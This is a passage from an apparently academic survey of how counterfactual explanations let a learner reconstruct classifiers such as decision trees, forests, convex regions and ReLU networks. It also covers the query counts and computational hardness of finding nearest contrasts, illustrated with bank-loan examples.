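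### When the explainer chooses the examples

The oracle in a contrast query may pick the least helpful of the nearest contrasts. An explainer who wants to teach the rule might instead choose the examples freely. The specification number of a rule is the smallest number of labelled inputs that fit that rule and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of a class is the largest specification number of any rule in it.

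A teacher can be far quicker than a learner working alone. If the bank with the hidden profile wants to disclose it, one labelled applicant is enough, whereas a learner may need 255 contrasts to find it. But a teacher who can only show labelled examples can be slower than a learner with contrasts. To teach an "and" rule that requires all 20 features, the teacher has to show, for each feature, a refused applicant who lacks only that feature. This takes 20 examples, while a single contrast to the all-0s string identifies the rule.

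The difference can be much greater. Suppose a rule on eight features gives label 1 to at most one string. To teach the rule "always 0", the teacher has to show all 256 strings, since any string left out might be the exception. A learner with contrast queries asks about one string and is told that no contrast exists. The learner can then infer all 256 labels because it knows how the oracle searches.

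The specification number also measures how hard it is to verify a rule that somebody already claims to know. Suppose the bank tells an auditor which profile it accepts without a guarantor. The auditor asks about that profile, and if the bank approves it, the claim is confirmed. If the bank refuses it, the claim is false, but the auditor still has almost the whole search ahead of her. Finding a rule is never cheaper than verifying it with the same kind of query, since a learner that has found the rule holds replies that no other rule fits. The difference is that someone who verifies can choose her questions to suit one rule, while someone who searches needs a plan that works for all of them. (Work on recovering decision trees judges a method by comparing these two costs.)

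Some settings fall between a free choice of examples and an unhelpful oracle. In *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples*, by Wang, Singla and Chen, a greedy teacher picks among the contrasts that each query allows. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) studies counterexamples that are less hostile than those in Angluin's model, and cites earlier work by Kumar, Chen and Singla on a teacher who picks the best counterexample. If the target is a single hidden string, a helpful teacher returns it at once, while a hostile oracle rules out one candidate at a time.

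If the explainer must give a nearest contrast, its choice can help the learner only when several contrasts tie for nearest. Suppose all ten switches in the hall are wired to the lamp. A helpful explainer can flip a new switch in every reply, so a learner who asks about one switch at a time can identify all ten in five queries. But if only one switch is wired, the explainer has to flip that one every time, and the learner still needs nine queries to establish that the others do nothing.

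## How many contrasts recover trees, convex regions and neural networks?

Decision trees and neural networks can represent far more complicated rules than a threshold or a straight line, so a learner may accept a copy that is useful but imperfect. The strictest standard is that the copy has the same parameters as the original, which labels and contrasts cannot establish. A weaker standard is functional equivalence, which means that the copy labels every input as the original does. Exact identification requires slightly more than equivalence, because the learner must also have ruled out every other classifier in the class and so know that its copy is equivalent. The loosest standard is fidelity, the share of inputs in some set that the copy and the original label the same way.

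### Recovering a tree one region at a time

A decision tree asks one question at a time about an input and gives a label at the end of each branch. Suppose a bank scales income and savings to run from 0 to 1 and uses this tree:

- if savings are at most 0.2, refuse;
- else if income is at most 0.6, refer the applicant to a loan officer;
- otherwise, approve.

Each question compares one feature with a fixed number, so the tree divides the applicants into rectangles, or boxes if there are more than two features. A random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, does the same, so a single large tree can reproduce it.

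In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) recover such models by cutting the input space into smaller and smaller regions. Their algorithm starts with the whole input space and repeats three steps.

1. It asks about the centre of a region and requests the nearest contrast within that region.
2. If there is a contrast, it cuts the region in two at the new value of the feature that changed. (If several features changed, it cuts once for each.)
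3. If there is no contrast, it gives the whole region the label of the centre.

For the bank's tree, this takes seven queries.

| Region | Centre (income, savings) | Label | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | (0.5, 0.5) | refer | (0.6, 0.5) |
| Income up to 0.6 | (0.3, 0.5) | refer | (0.3, 0.2) |
| Income up to 0.6, savings up to 0.2 | (0.3, 0.1) | refuse | none |
| Income up to 0.6, savings above 0.2 | (0.3, 0.6) | refer | none |
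| Income above 0.6 | (0.8, 0.5) | approve | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Income above 0.6, savings up to 0.2 | (0.8, 0.1) | refuse | none |
| Income above 0.6, savings above 0.2 | (0.8, 0.6) | approve | none |

The contrasts give the exact numbers in the bank's questions. The nearest point of a rectangle differs from the input only in the features that are out of range, and each of those moves only to the rectangle's edge. That edge is always a number from one of the tree's questions.

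The copy splits on income first and has four final regions, while the bank's tree splits on savings first and has three. The two are still functionally equivalent. The learner has verified this with the oracle, which confirmed that each of the four regions has only one label.

### An oracle that searches where it is told

This algorithm needs more than an ordinary contrast query, because the learner also chooses the region where the oracle must search. Deployed explanation services rarely offer that choice, according to *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how explanations help people copy models.

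The extra power can greatly reduce the number of contrasts needed. For the bank with the hidden profile, one search confined to applicants without a guarantor replaces up to 255 ordinary contrasts.

For trees with numeric features, the confined search also lets the learner confirm that it has found the whole tree. Under the straight-line distance, an ordinary contrast shows that a disc around the query has a single label. A finite number of discs can't fill a rectangle, so a small exception could always remain in the gaps. A learner with ordinary contrasts might find every number in the bank's tree and still be unable to rule out another question in it.

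### Finding a tree and checking one

The number of queries depends on how many different cut-offs the tree uses. If feature *i* has *sᵢ* cut-offs, the cut-offs divide the input space into a grid of *R* = (*s*₁ + 1)(*s*₂ + 1)…(*sₘ* + 1) boxes. In the worst case, the algorithm separates all *R* boxes, which takes *R* − 1 queries that return a contrast and *R* that return none, or 2*R* − 1 in total. The bank's tree has one cut-off on each feature, so *R* is 4 and the total is 7.

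With *n* cut-offs in total, the grid has the most boxes when they are spread evenly over the *m* features. The worst case therefore grows in proportion to (1 + *n*/*m*)*ᵐ*.

For some models, no method can do better. If the labels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, any method has to check every square. For others, the learner needs extra queries because it makes the cuts in an unlucky order. In the example, the first contrast concerned income, so the learner had to find the savings cut-off twice, once on each side of the income cut. Starting with savings would have taken five queries.

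Khouna and colleagues assess the number of queries a learner needs with competitive analysis, a method from the study of algorithms that must act before they have all the information. They divide this number by the number needed by someone who already knows the model and only has to verify it. For a tree with a single branch, like the bank's, they say the verifier needs 2*n* + 1 queries, one for each cut-off and one for each of the *n* + 1 final regions.

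That seems too many, because the verifier can just check that none of the three regions she expects contains a contrast, without having to find the cut-offs. In slides from October 2025, Khouna and colleagues use *n* + 1 instead, which makes the learner look worse.

| Cut-offs | Features | Learner's worst case | Divided by 2*n* + 1 | Divided by *n* + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 7/5 | 7/3 |
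| 4 | 2 | 17 | 17/9 | 17/5 |
| 40 | 10 | 19,531,249 | about 241,000 | about 476,000 |

Choosing a different point in each region does not improve the worst case, because for any point the learner queries, some tree has its least useful cut-off closest to that point. Khouna and colleagues prove that no method that only repeatedly divides regions at the contrasts can achieve a better ratio, but they leave open whether a different kind of method could.

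### Trees and forests trained on real data

A decision tree trained on data is unlikely to have its cut-offs in the worst possible places. Khouna and colleagues trained 40 trees on each of five public datasets, including US census records (41 features), credit-card clients (14 features) and student performance (43 features). The trees had a maximum depth of between four and ten splits, or no depth limit.

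The algorithm recovered the trees exactly. The only earlier method with a comparable guarantee, PathFinding by Tramèr and colleagues (2016), uses labels instead of contrasts, but it needs each reply to identify the branch of the tree the input reached. PathFinding usually took orders of magnitude more queries. The difference was smaller for large trees on the census and student data, the two datasets with the most features, as expected given how quickly the new algorithm's worst-case number of queries grows with *m*.

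Khouna and colleagues also recovered random forests trained on COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend. A forest with five trees and 487 nodes took 74 queries on average, while one with 50 trees and 9,151 nodes took only 148. Many of the trees in a large forest are redundant, and across all the forests, doubling the number of nodes raised the number of queries by about 30%.

These forests may have been unusually easy to copy, because this version of COMPAS has only five features. Khouna and colleagues did not test forests on the larger datasets, where the number of boxes could be far greater.

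For comparison, Khouna and colleagues gave two older methods 3,000 queries for each forest. Both methods train a new model on the replies, and the copies agreed with the forests on 98% to 100% of inputs, after rounding. These scores do not establish functional equivalence. A copy that is wrong on one input in a thousand has a 5% chance of agreeing with the original on all of 3,000 randomly drawn inputs, the number used for the main measure of fidelity.

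In the main experiments, the oracle was optimisation software that guarantees a nearest contrast. Khouna and colleagues then replaced it with a much simpler search, which looked through the training data in the region for an input with another label and, if it found none, tried up to 1,000 random inputs. The search then moved this input towards the query until the label was about to change. Recovering the forests took almost exactly as many queries as before.

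The contrasts therefore do not have to be the nearest ones. A badly placed cut only wastes queries, since the algorithm goes on to check both halves. But if the search fails to find a contrast in a region that has one, the algorithm gives the whole region one label and so mislabels part of it. This happened with the census data, where the simple search missed some contrasts and the copies were nearly perfect but not exact.

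### Convex regions

Some classifiers have slanted or curved boundaries. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) first consider classifiers whose approved region is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. They assume that the explainer gives contrasts only to refused applicants and chooses the contrast nearest to the applicant in l2 distance.

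Suppose a bank scales the amount and term of each loan to between 0 and 1. It approves every loan within 0.4 of a standard loan at (0.5, 0.5), so the approved loans form a disc. An applicant refused a loan at (0.95, 0.5) receives the contrast (0.9, 0.5). As with a linear classifier, the step from the refused loan to the contrast is perpendicular to the boundary where they meet, so the line "amount = 0.9" is tangent to the disc. A convex region never crosses its tangents, so the bank refuses every loan with an amount above 0.9.

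Each contrast in a new direction gives another tangent, and the tangents enclose the disc in a polygon. With more than two features, the tangents are hyperplanes and enclose the region in a polytope, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. The number of contrasts the learner needs therefore depends on how closely a polytope with *n* faces can fit around a curved shape, which geometers had already studied.

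If the learner guesses that the bank approves every loan inside the polygon, it is wrong about the loans between the polygon and the disc. With evenly spaced tangents, the share of possible loans in that gap falls quickly as the number of tangents grows.

| Contrasts | Share of loans labelled wrongly |
|---|---|
| 4 | 13.7% |
| 8 | 2.8% |
| 16 | 0.66% |
| 32 | 0.16% |

Once there are a few tangents, doubling their number cuts the error to about a quarter. The learner can also tell how uncertain it still is. Because the approved region is convex and the contrasts lie on its edge, the bank must approve every loan inside the polygon that has the contrasts as its corners. The learner is uncertain only about loans between this polygon and the outer one, which are 1.9% of all loans with 16 contrasts.

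Dissanayake and Dutta's theorem covers applicants drawn at random, any number of features *d* and any convex region with a smooth boundary. When the number of contrasts *n* is large, the expected error is at most on the order of

*n*^(−2/(*d* − 1)).

For two features this is 1/*n*², the rate in the table. With more features, the error falls much more slowly. To make it ten times smaller, the learner needs ten times as many contrasts with three features, 100,000 times as many with 11, and ten billion times as many with 21.

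Dissanayake and Dutta call this an exact relationship, but it seems safer to read it as an upper limit, because the error in their simulations with spherical boundaries fell faster than the formula predicts.

One contrast is enough to identify a flat boundary, however many features there are, because the boundary has the same tangent everywhere. If the learner knew that the approved region was a ball, two contrasts would normally be enough. Every step from an applicant to her contrast would lie on a line through the centre, and two such lines cross there. If the learner knows only that the region is convex and its boundary is curved, no finite number of contrasts identifies it exactly.

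If the refused region is convex instead, the contrasts still give tangents, which now enclose the refusals. But applicants close together inside a convex region can have contrasts far apart, so Dissanayake and Dutta expect the learner to need a denser set of queries. If neither region is convex, a tangent shows only the direction of the boundary near the contrast, and the learner can't use it to classify inputs further away with certainty.

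### Neural networks with flat pieces

Usually neither side of a neural network's decision boundary is convex, but in many networks the boundary consists of flat pieces. In a ReLU network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output is therefore linear within each of many regions of the input space, so the pieces of its boundary lie on hyperplanes and meet at creases.

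A contrast on a flat piece determines the hyperplane in which the piece lies. Dissanayake and Dutta therefore ask how many queries it takes to get a contrast on every part of the boundary. They divide the input space into small cubes and assume that the boundary is flat inside every cube it passes through. (This is false for cubes that contain a crease, but if the cubes are small enough, they make up a negligible share of the total.)

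Let *k* be the number of cubes that the boundary passes through. For each of these cubes, some share of all possible inputs have their nearest contrast in it, and *v* is the smallest of these shares. A randomly drawn query misses a particular cube with probability at most 1 − *v*, and *n* independent queries all miss it with probability at most (1 − *v*)*ⁿ*. Adding up these probabilities for the *k* cubes gives

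probability of a contrast in every cube ≥ 1 − *k*(1 − *v*)*ⁿ*.

If the boundary passes through seven cubes and each contains the contrasts of at least 2% of inputs, 245 queries succeed with probability at least 95%.

With many features, the guarantee becomes very weak. Suppose there are ten features, the cubes have sides of length 0.1, and the boundary is as large as one face of the input space. By Dissanayake and Dutta's estimate, the boundary passes through at least 700 million cubes. At least one of these cubes then contains the contrasts of at most one in 700 million inputs, and the formula requires more than 16 billion queries for a 95% chance of success. Yet if this boundary were a single flat piece, one contrast would determine all of it. The formula requires so many queries because the guarantee depends on finding a contrast in every cube, even when many cubes contain parts of the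 same piece.

The learner also cannot use the formula to decide when to stop, because both *k* and *v* depend on the network it is trying to copy. Dissanayake and Dutta acknowledge that they have no exact expression for either. The learner may have a contrast on every piece of the boundary without knowing it, so the theorem does not provide the exact identification that the tree algorithm achieves.

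The number of queries needed also depends on whether approved applicants receive contrasts. If only refused applicants do, even a linear rule can take many random queries to identify, because the learner gets only a label for each approved applicant. If the bank refuses 10% of possible applicants, the learner needs 29 random queries for a 95% chance of receiving at least one contrast.

Dissanayake and Dutta have another result for contrasts that lie near the boundary but are not exactly nearest. It assumes that each model computes a probability of approval before it decides, and that this probability never changes faster than a certain rate. Suppose the copy and the original give the same probability at every contrast, and every point on the original's boundary is within distance δ of a contrast. Then the two probabilities differ by at most δ times the sum of the two models' maximum rates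 of change anywhere on that boundary. With maximum rates of 2 and 3 and a δ of 0.05, the difference is at most 0.25. The result does not apply to decision trees, because their output jumps at every cut-off.

### Training a copy on contrasts

Experiments on copying models from their contrasts began before these theorems. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained a new model on the labels and contrasts they collected from an existing one. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports that their copies reached a fidelity of about 93% on the census data with 1,000 queries, although the attacker knew only the distribution of each feature separately. In DualCF, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) also collected the contrast of each contrast, which gave them examples from both sides of the boundary.

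Using a contrast as an ordinary training example can put the copy's boundary in the wrong place, because training methods tend to keep the boundary some distance from all the examples. If only refused applicants receive contrasts, the copy will place its boundary between the applicants and their contrasts and approve people the original refuses. DualCF corrects for this, but it also needs contrasts for approved inputs.

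Dissanayake and Dutta propose a different correction. They train the copy to give each contrast an approval probability of at least 0.5, with no penalty for a higher one. This keeps the copy's boundary close to the contrasts without pushing them deep into the approved region. They tested the method on networks with two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units, using 400 queries and receiving contrasts only for refusals. The copies had the same architecture as the originals, and they averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

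| Dataset | Test data, older method | Test data, new method | Random inputs, older method | Random inputs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Credit-card default | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Home-equity credit | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

On the census data, copies made with the older method, by Aïvodji and colleagues, agreed with the originals on 91% of real records but only 84% of inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space, so the choice of test inputs matters. A competitor who wants to predict the bank's decisions about typical customers may care only about the first figure. An auditor looking for strange decisions in rare cases needs the second or, better still, a proof of equivalence.

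Copies with an extra hidden layer did almost as well, so the attacker does not have to know the network's architecture. The type of contrast mattered more. On the home-equity data, with 200 queries, fidelity on test data was 96% both for contrasts that minimised the l2 distance and for contrasts taken from a list of real people. It was only 82% for contrasts that a generative model had produced to look realistic. These generated contrasts often lay well inside the approved region, so they gave little information about the boundary's location. With them, the new method's fidelity on random inputs was 78%, compared with 85% for the older method.

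Exactly nearest contrasts are not always the best training examples either. Khouna and colleagues tested two copying methods, DualCF and that of Aïvodji and colleagues, on trees and forests. The copies were mostly better with contrasts from DiCE, a popular program that does not guarantee nearest contrasts. DiCE's contrasts were more varied and covered more of the input space. The two copying methods don't use the fact that a contrast is nearest, so they don't benefit from the labels this fact implies.

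The exact methods in *SoK* are for trees, forests and linear classifiers. For networks, the theory consists of probabilistic guarantees such as Dissanayake and Dutta's, and experiments show high agreement between the copy and the original for small networks on tabular data. Otto and colleagues note that for many classes of models, nobody has established how many queries it takes to copy a model completely.

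### Explaining a model and keeping it private

Khouna and colleagues see a conflict between these results and laws that require explanations, such as the transparency rules in Article 13 of the EU's AI Act. They suggest that companies could limit the number of queries, restrict the regions people can search, or look for suspicious patterns in the queries.

A limit on the number of queries would have to be very low to protect a forest that 148 queries can recover. Restricting the regions that users can search would be more effective, because the tree algorithm depends on searches confined to a region. But an applicant who asks what she could do without finding a guarantor is also asking for a confined search, and a bank that refuses to answer withholds the advice she most needs.

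Keeping explanations secret may protect a model less than expected. Magara and colleagues examined an attack that uses LIME, a popular program that scores the importance of features and divides each feature's values into ranges. The scores gave the attacker no consistent advantage. The ranges helped a lot, but LIME derives them from the distribution of the data, so an attacker could estimate them from a few records of her own.

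Magara and colleagues then built an attack that uses only the model's predictions. It takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the interval between them to find the boundary. For models with continuous features, its fidelity was 7 percentage points higher than that of the attack that used explanations. Their experiments did not include contrasts, which give much more information about the boundary than LIME's ranges do. The attacker could also see the model's probabilities as well as its labels.

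Applicants, as well as competitors, may have reason to copy a model. Dissanayake and Dutta point out that applying for a credit card can lower a person's credit score. Applicants who pooled their explanations could build a copy of the bank's model and check their chances before applying.

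## How hard is it to find a nearest contrast?

The bounds so far count contrasts but don't include the work of finding them. For some models, no known method is guaranteed to find a nearest contrast in a reasonable time. The difficulty depends on what the explainer can see. A bank can inspect its own model, while an outside auditor may only be able to submit inputs and read the labels.

### When the explainer can inspect the model

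Complexity theory mostly deals with yes/no questions, so Barceló and colleagues ask whether changing at most *k* features can alter an input's label. An explainer that can answer this question can also find the distance to the nearest contrast by repeatedly halving the range of possible values of *k*. With 20 features, this takes at most five answers.

For a linear classifier with yes/no features, the explainer only has to sort the possible changes by how much they help. Suppose a bank gives 5 points for a guarantor, 3 for a job and 2 for savings, subtracts 4 for a debt, and approves any total of at least 6. An applicant with a debt and nothing in her favour has −4 points, so she needs 10 more. Her possible changes are worth 5, 4, 3 and 2 points. The best two add only 9 points and the best three add 12, so her nearest contrast changes three facts.

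Decision trees are also easy. For each branch that ends in the other label, the explainer counts the answers the applicant would have to change, and the smallest count is the distance to the nearest contrast. In a decision diagram, branches can merge again, so there may be too many paths to list. The explainer instead works backwards from the labels and records, for each test, the fewest changes needed to get from there to the other label. This works as long as no path tests the same feature twice. Decision lists with one feature per test are trees of this kind, so each of their contrasts is easy to compute, even though a learner may need exponentially many of them.

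Finding a nearest contrast is much harder for neural networks. Suppose the corridors of a gallery meet at junctions, and every corridor needs a guard at one end or both. A network has one yes/no feature per junction, for whether a guard stands there, and gives label 1 when every corridor is covered. It needs only one hidden layer, with a unit for each corridor that outputs 1 if both ends are empty and 0 otherwise. The empty gallery has label 0, and its nearest contrast covers every corridor with as few guards as possible. Finding the smallest placement is a hard problem called vertex cover, and Barceló and colleagues use it to prove that deciding whether a contrast exists within *k* changes is NP-complete for networks. A contrast within *k* changes is easy to check once found. But a method that always answered the question in polynomial time would also solve many other problems for which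 nobody has such a method. It could exist only if the complexity classes P and NP were equal, which most researchers doubt.

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, collect such results for other models. ("NP-hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.)

| Model with yes/no features | Can at most *k* changes alter the label? |
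|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial |
| Decision tree or diagram | polynomial |
| Ensemble of linear classifiers | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of decision diagrams | NP-complete |
| Trees whose scores add up | NP-hard |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | NP-complete |

Combining several easy models is thus enough to make the question hard. The choice of distance can matter too. With numeric features, the question becomes solvable in polynomial time for nearest-neighbour classifiers under the l2 distance but stays NP-complete under l1. Most known results assume yes/no features, and Artelt and colleagues describe numeric features as largely unexplored.

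The question is already NP-complete for networks with a few layers, so the table does not separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues use a finer classification, which treats *k* as a small number and measures how the difficulty grows with network size. By this measure, the question is strictly easier for 6-layer networks than for 36-layer ones, under a standard assumption and with a limit on the precision of the weights.

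Proving that a contrast is nearest is itself hard. An input's label is enough to confirm that it is a contrast, but confirming that it is nearest requires ruling out every nearer input. Amgoud and Cooper show that, when the classifier is a logical formula, this check is as hard as proving that a formula can never be true.

### Settling for a contrast that is close enough

One way to make the search easier is to accept a minimal contrastive feature set, even though a smaller one may exist. Amgoud and Cooper show that for a formula with *n* yes/no features, finding a minimal set takes at most *n* calls to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each call may be slow in the worst case, but such solvers are often fast in practice.

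For a monotone classifier, in which gaining a fact never turns label 1 into label 0, the explainer doesn't need a solver. It gives a refused applicant every fact she lacks, then removes these facts one at a time, restoring any whose removal gets her refused again.

The result can be far from the nearest contrast. Suppose ten corridors each connect an outer junction to a central one, so a single guard at the centre covers them all. If the explainer starts with a guard at all eleven junctions and removes the central one first, the other ten must stay. Artelt and colleagues list monotone classifiers as an easy case, but this can only be true for finding minimal sets, because the gallery network is monotone and finding its nearest contrasts is as hard as finding the smallest placement of guards.

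An explainer might instead look for a contrast that is at most, say, twice as far away as the nearest one. But Artelt and colleagues cite an earlier result that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor much better than ln *n* for ReLU networks with *n* neurons under the l1 distance. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about seven.

Artelt and colleagues prove a hardness result for the score that Wachter and colleagues' method minimises, which is the size of the change plus a penalty for missing the requested prediction. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a score within a factor of 2ⁿ of the best, or within any similar exponential factor, even for a network with one hidden layer. The proof builds a network that outputs 0 if its input satisfies a given logical formula and an enormous number otherwise. If the formula can be satisfied, any input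 that scores within the permitted factor must produce an output of 0, so it satisfies the formula.

The enormous factor comes from the penalty, not from contrasts being exponentially far away. With 20 yes/no features, any contrast is at most 20 times as far away as the nearest one. The proof shows that it is hard to find any input at all with the requested output.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the smallest set of features whose change alters one prediction. For neural networks and tree ensembles, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a set within any bounded factor of the smallest size unless P equals NP, even if the dataset that supplies the new values contains only one record.

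It can be easier to find out which features matter to a bank's decisions in general than to tell one applicant the least she would have to change. For the general question, Bassan and colleagues look for a small set of features that, when given new values, changes the label often enough on average over the whole dataset. Adding a feature to the set never lowers this average, and if the features are independent, each addition helps less as the set grows. A simple method that keeps adding the most helpful feature therefore finds a set whose size is within a factor of the order of ln |*D*| of the smallest, where |*D*| is the number of records.

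### When the explainer sees only labels

An explainer that can only query the model for labels can always search for a nearest contrast by changing one fact about the applicant at a time, then two at a time, and so on. If there are 1,000 yes/no facts and the nearest contrast differs from the applicant in three of them, the search may need about 167 million queries.

*A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) does much better for monotone models with low sensitivity. A model's sensitivity at an input is the number of features that would each change the label if changed alone, and the model's overall sensitivity *S* is its highest sensitivity at any input. The first bank, which approves anyone who has a guarantor or has both a job and savings, has sensitivity 2. An "and" rule that lists five facts has sensitivity 5, however many other facts the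 bank records.

If the nearest contrast is Δ changes away and there are *m* features, their algorithm finds all the nearest contrasts, with high probability, using

*S*^(*O*(Δ)) · log *m*

label queries, where *O*(Δ) stands for at most some constant times Δ. Searching outwards takes *m*^(*O*(Δ)), so the number of features has moved from the base of the power into a logarithm.

The algorithm uses a decision tree that reproduces the model exactly, but it never writes out the whole tree. It chooses the tests by finding a small set of features that can fix the label, testing those, and repeating this on what remains. In a monotone model, every input has a sufficient reason with at most *S* features, and the depth of the tree depends only on *S*. The algorithm follows the applicant's path through the tree. A contrast one change away must differ from her in a feature tested on that path, since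 otherwise it would follow the same path and get the same label. To find a contrast two changes away, the algorithm changes one feature tested on her path, follows the new path, and changes a feature tested there.

Any search that changes one feature at a time can take far more queries than one that changes many at once. Suppose the bank approves anyone who has one particular feature out of 1,000, and the explainer does not know which. If each query differs from an earlier one in a single feature, finding the right feature may take about 1,000 queries. An explainer that changes half of the remaining candidates in each query needs ten.

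No explainer can avoid the power of *S*, however. In Blanc and colleagues' lower bound, the bank looks at 20 facts and approves anyone with at least four of them or with exactly one particular combination of three. The applicant has none of them. The explainer learns something only from a query with exactly three of the facts, and each such query tests one of 1,140 possible combinations. It may therefore need 1,139 queries. Picking queries at random, it still needs at least 569 for an even chance of success.

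Whether the new algorithm beats the outward search in a given case depends on the constant in the exponent, which the theorem does not specify. The following figures are for *S* = 20 and Δ = 3.

| Features | Outward search | Bound if the exponent is Δ | Bound if the exponent is 2Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 167 million | 80,000 | 640 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 160,000 | 1.3 billion |

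With a thousand features the bound may promise no improvement at all. With a million, the improvement is enormous either way.

### Why monotonicity matters so much

In a monotone model, one label can determine many others. If the bank refuses an applicant who has every fact except a job, it refuses everyone without a job. Suppose the bank uses an "and" rule that requires five of 20 facts, so the nearest contrast to an applicant with none of the facts has exactly those five. Six labels then prove that this contrast is nearest: an approval for the contrast itself, and a refusal for each of the five applicants who lack one required fact and have everything else. If nothing is known about the model, the same proof takes 6,197 labels.

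Two labels are also enough to tell whether a monotone model has any contrasts. If the model makes the same decision when none of the facts hold as when all of them do, it makes that decision for every applicant. Blanc and colleagues' algorithm uses this test to recognise the end of a path. If the model isn't monotone, a single exceptional profile could be anywhere, so with 20 facts an explainer might need more than a million labels to find one contrast.

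The step that finds small sufficient reasons also becomes harder without monotonicity. Blanc, Koch and colleagues prove in *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) that the number of label queries it needs can then grow exponentially with the size of the reason.

### The labels hidden inside a contrast

The earlier bounds do not count the work of finding a contrast. One contrast identifies an "and" rule without negations, while identifying it from labels alone takes *m* queries. But an explainer that has access only to labels needs at least *m* queries in the worst case to find that contrast, because finding it amounts to identifying the rule.

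The same argument applies to any class of rules. A learner that has only labels can compute each contrast that an explainer would give it. So the number of contrasts, multiplied by the most labels needed to compute any one of them, is at least the number of labels the learner would need without contrasts.

| Class | Labels alone | Contrasts | Labels the costliest contrast must take |
|---|---|---|---|
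| "And" rules without negations, 20 features | 20 | 1 | at least 20 |
| "And" rules with negations, 20 features | 1,048,575 | 2 | at least 524,288 |
| Profile hidden behind two exceptions, 10 features | 255 | 255 | 1 |

In the last row, the explainer needs only one label because the learner could have predicted the rest of the reply. For numeric features, the explainer may need infinitely many labels, since a single contrast gives the bank's exact lending limit and no finite number of labels can determine it.

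The simple "and" rules need *m* labels only in the worst case, where the rule may list any number of features. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) shows that an explainer can find a small sufficient reason in a monotone model with a number of label queries proportional to *C* log *m*, where *C* is the largest number of features that any input needs for a sufficient reason. For the all-1s input of an "and" rule, the only sufficient reason is the full list of features in the rule.

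Suppose the rule lists five of 1,000 facts. The explainer starts with an applicant for whom all 1,000 are true and removes facts from the front of the list, using repeated halving to find the first one whose removal leads to a refusal. It restores that fact, leaves the earlier ones off, and continues from there. This takes at most 56 labels. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 43, because there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five facts out of 1,000. Finding the one contrast therefore takes roughly fifty labels here, rather than a thousand.

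A bank that can read its own rule needs almost no computation to find a nearest contrast, since it only has to consult the list. Nearest contrasts are also easy to calculate for boxes, from their limits, and for linear classifiers, from their weights. So for most models that a competitor can copy with one or two contrasts, the bank can supply those contrasts immediately.

### What current software guarantees

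Solvers make exact answers practical for small models, despite the worst-case results. Ignatiev and colleagues used solvers to find minimal contrastive feature sets for tree ensembles and ReLU networks, then compared these sets with the output of three popular search programs. The ensembles had 50 trees per class, each at most four tests deep. The networks had two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 units, and at most 1,121 parameters.

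| Method | Trees: success | Features changed | Seconds | Networks: success | Features changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver, minimal set | 100% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 100% | 2.1 | 0.06 |
| DiCE | 99.97% | 2.3 | 0.5 | 100% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.5 | 5.5 | 98% | 9.8 | 27.6 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 92% | 20.6 | 41.1 | 89% | 20.1 | 4.2 |

The numbers of features changed and seconds taken are averages, and "success" means that the input returned had a different label. DiCE tries random changes and then undoes those it can while keeping the new label. Growing Spheres samples inputs in increasingly wide shells around the applicant. Neither method proves that no nearer contrast exists. Counting changed features puts the method of Wachter and colleagues at a disadvantage, because it does not try to change few features.

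The solver guarantees only a minimal set, which need not be the smallest. DiCE changed fewer features than the solver's set contained in about 13% of the tree cases and 20% of the network cases. To prove that a contrast is nearest, the solver has to search for the smallest set, as the software that answered Khouna and colleagues' queries about forests did. Listing every nearest contrast is harder still. Ignatiev and colleagues' attempts to do this for their tree ensembles took at least 52 seconds on average, although half of the cases finished in about two seconds.

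These times are a poor guide to large networks, because an exact solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the model. According to Artelt and colleagues, the most popular methods for models with smooth outputs follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the prediction fastest. For trees and for features with categories, most software uses evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate inputs. Both methods usually return a valid contrast but guarantee nothing about its distance. An exception is a convex search problem, where a point that no small step can improve is also the best one overall.

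Artelt and colleagues suggest that explainers should often look for a contrast with reasonable properties instead of the nearest one. That may suit an applicant, who loses little if her advice involves three changes when two would have been enough. A learner loses more, because it can infer the labels of nearer points only with a proof that the contrast is the nearest, and most of this software does not supply one.

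## What do contrasts reveal when the form of the model is unknown?

A learner can copy a linear rule from one contrast only if it knows that the rule is linear. Most people who receive an explanation don't know what form the model takes. A bank's letter explaining a decision reads the same whether the bank uses a formula with three terms or a forest of a thousand decision trees. In their paper on when explanations are informative, Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation gives its recipient any information about the model's other decisions, rather than how many contrasts are needed to identify the model.

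### When does an explanation add something?

Günther and colleagues compare the classifiers that fit the decision on an application with those that also fit the explanation. Each classifier produces a pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. They call the explanation informative if, with positive probability over the choice of sample, it rules out some pattern that the decision alone allows.

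At the first bank, applicant 100 learned that 110 would have got the loan. A random sample of the eight possible applicants may well include 110, and her explanation then rules out every pattern in which the bank refuses 110. The explanation is therefore informative even if she started with all 256 rules.

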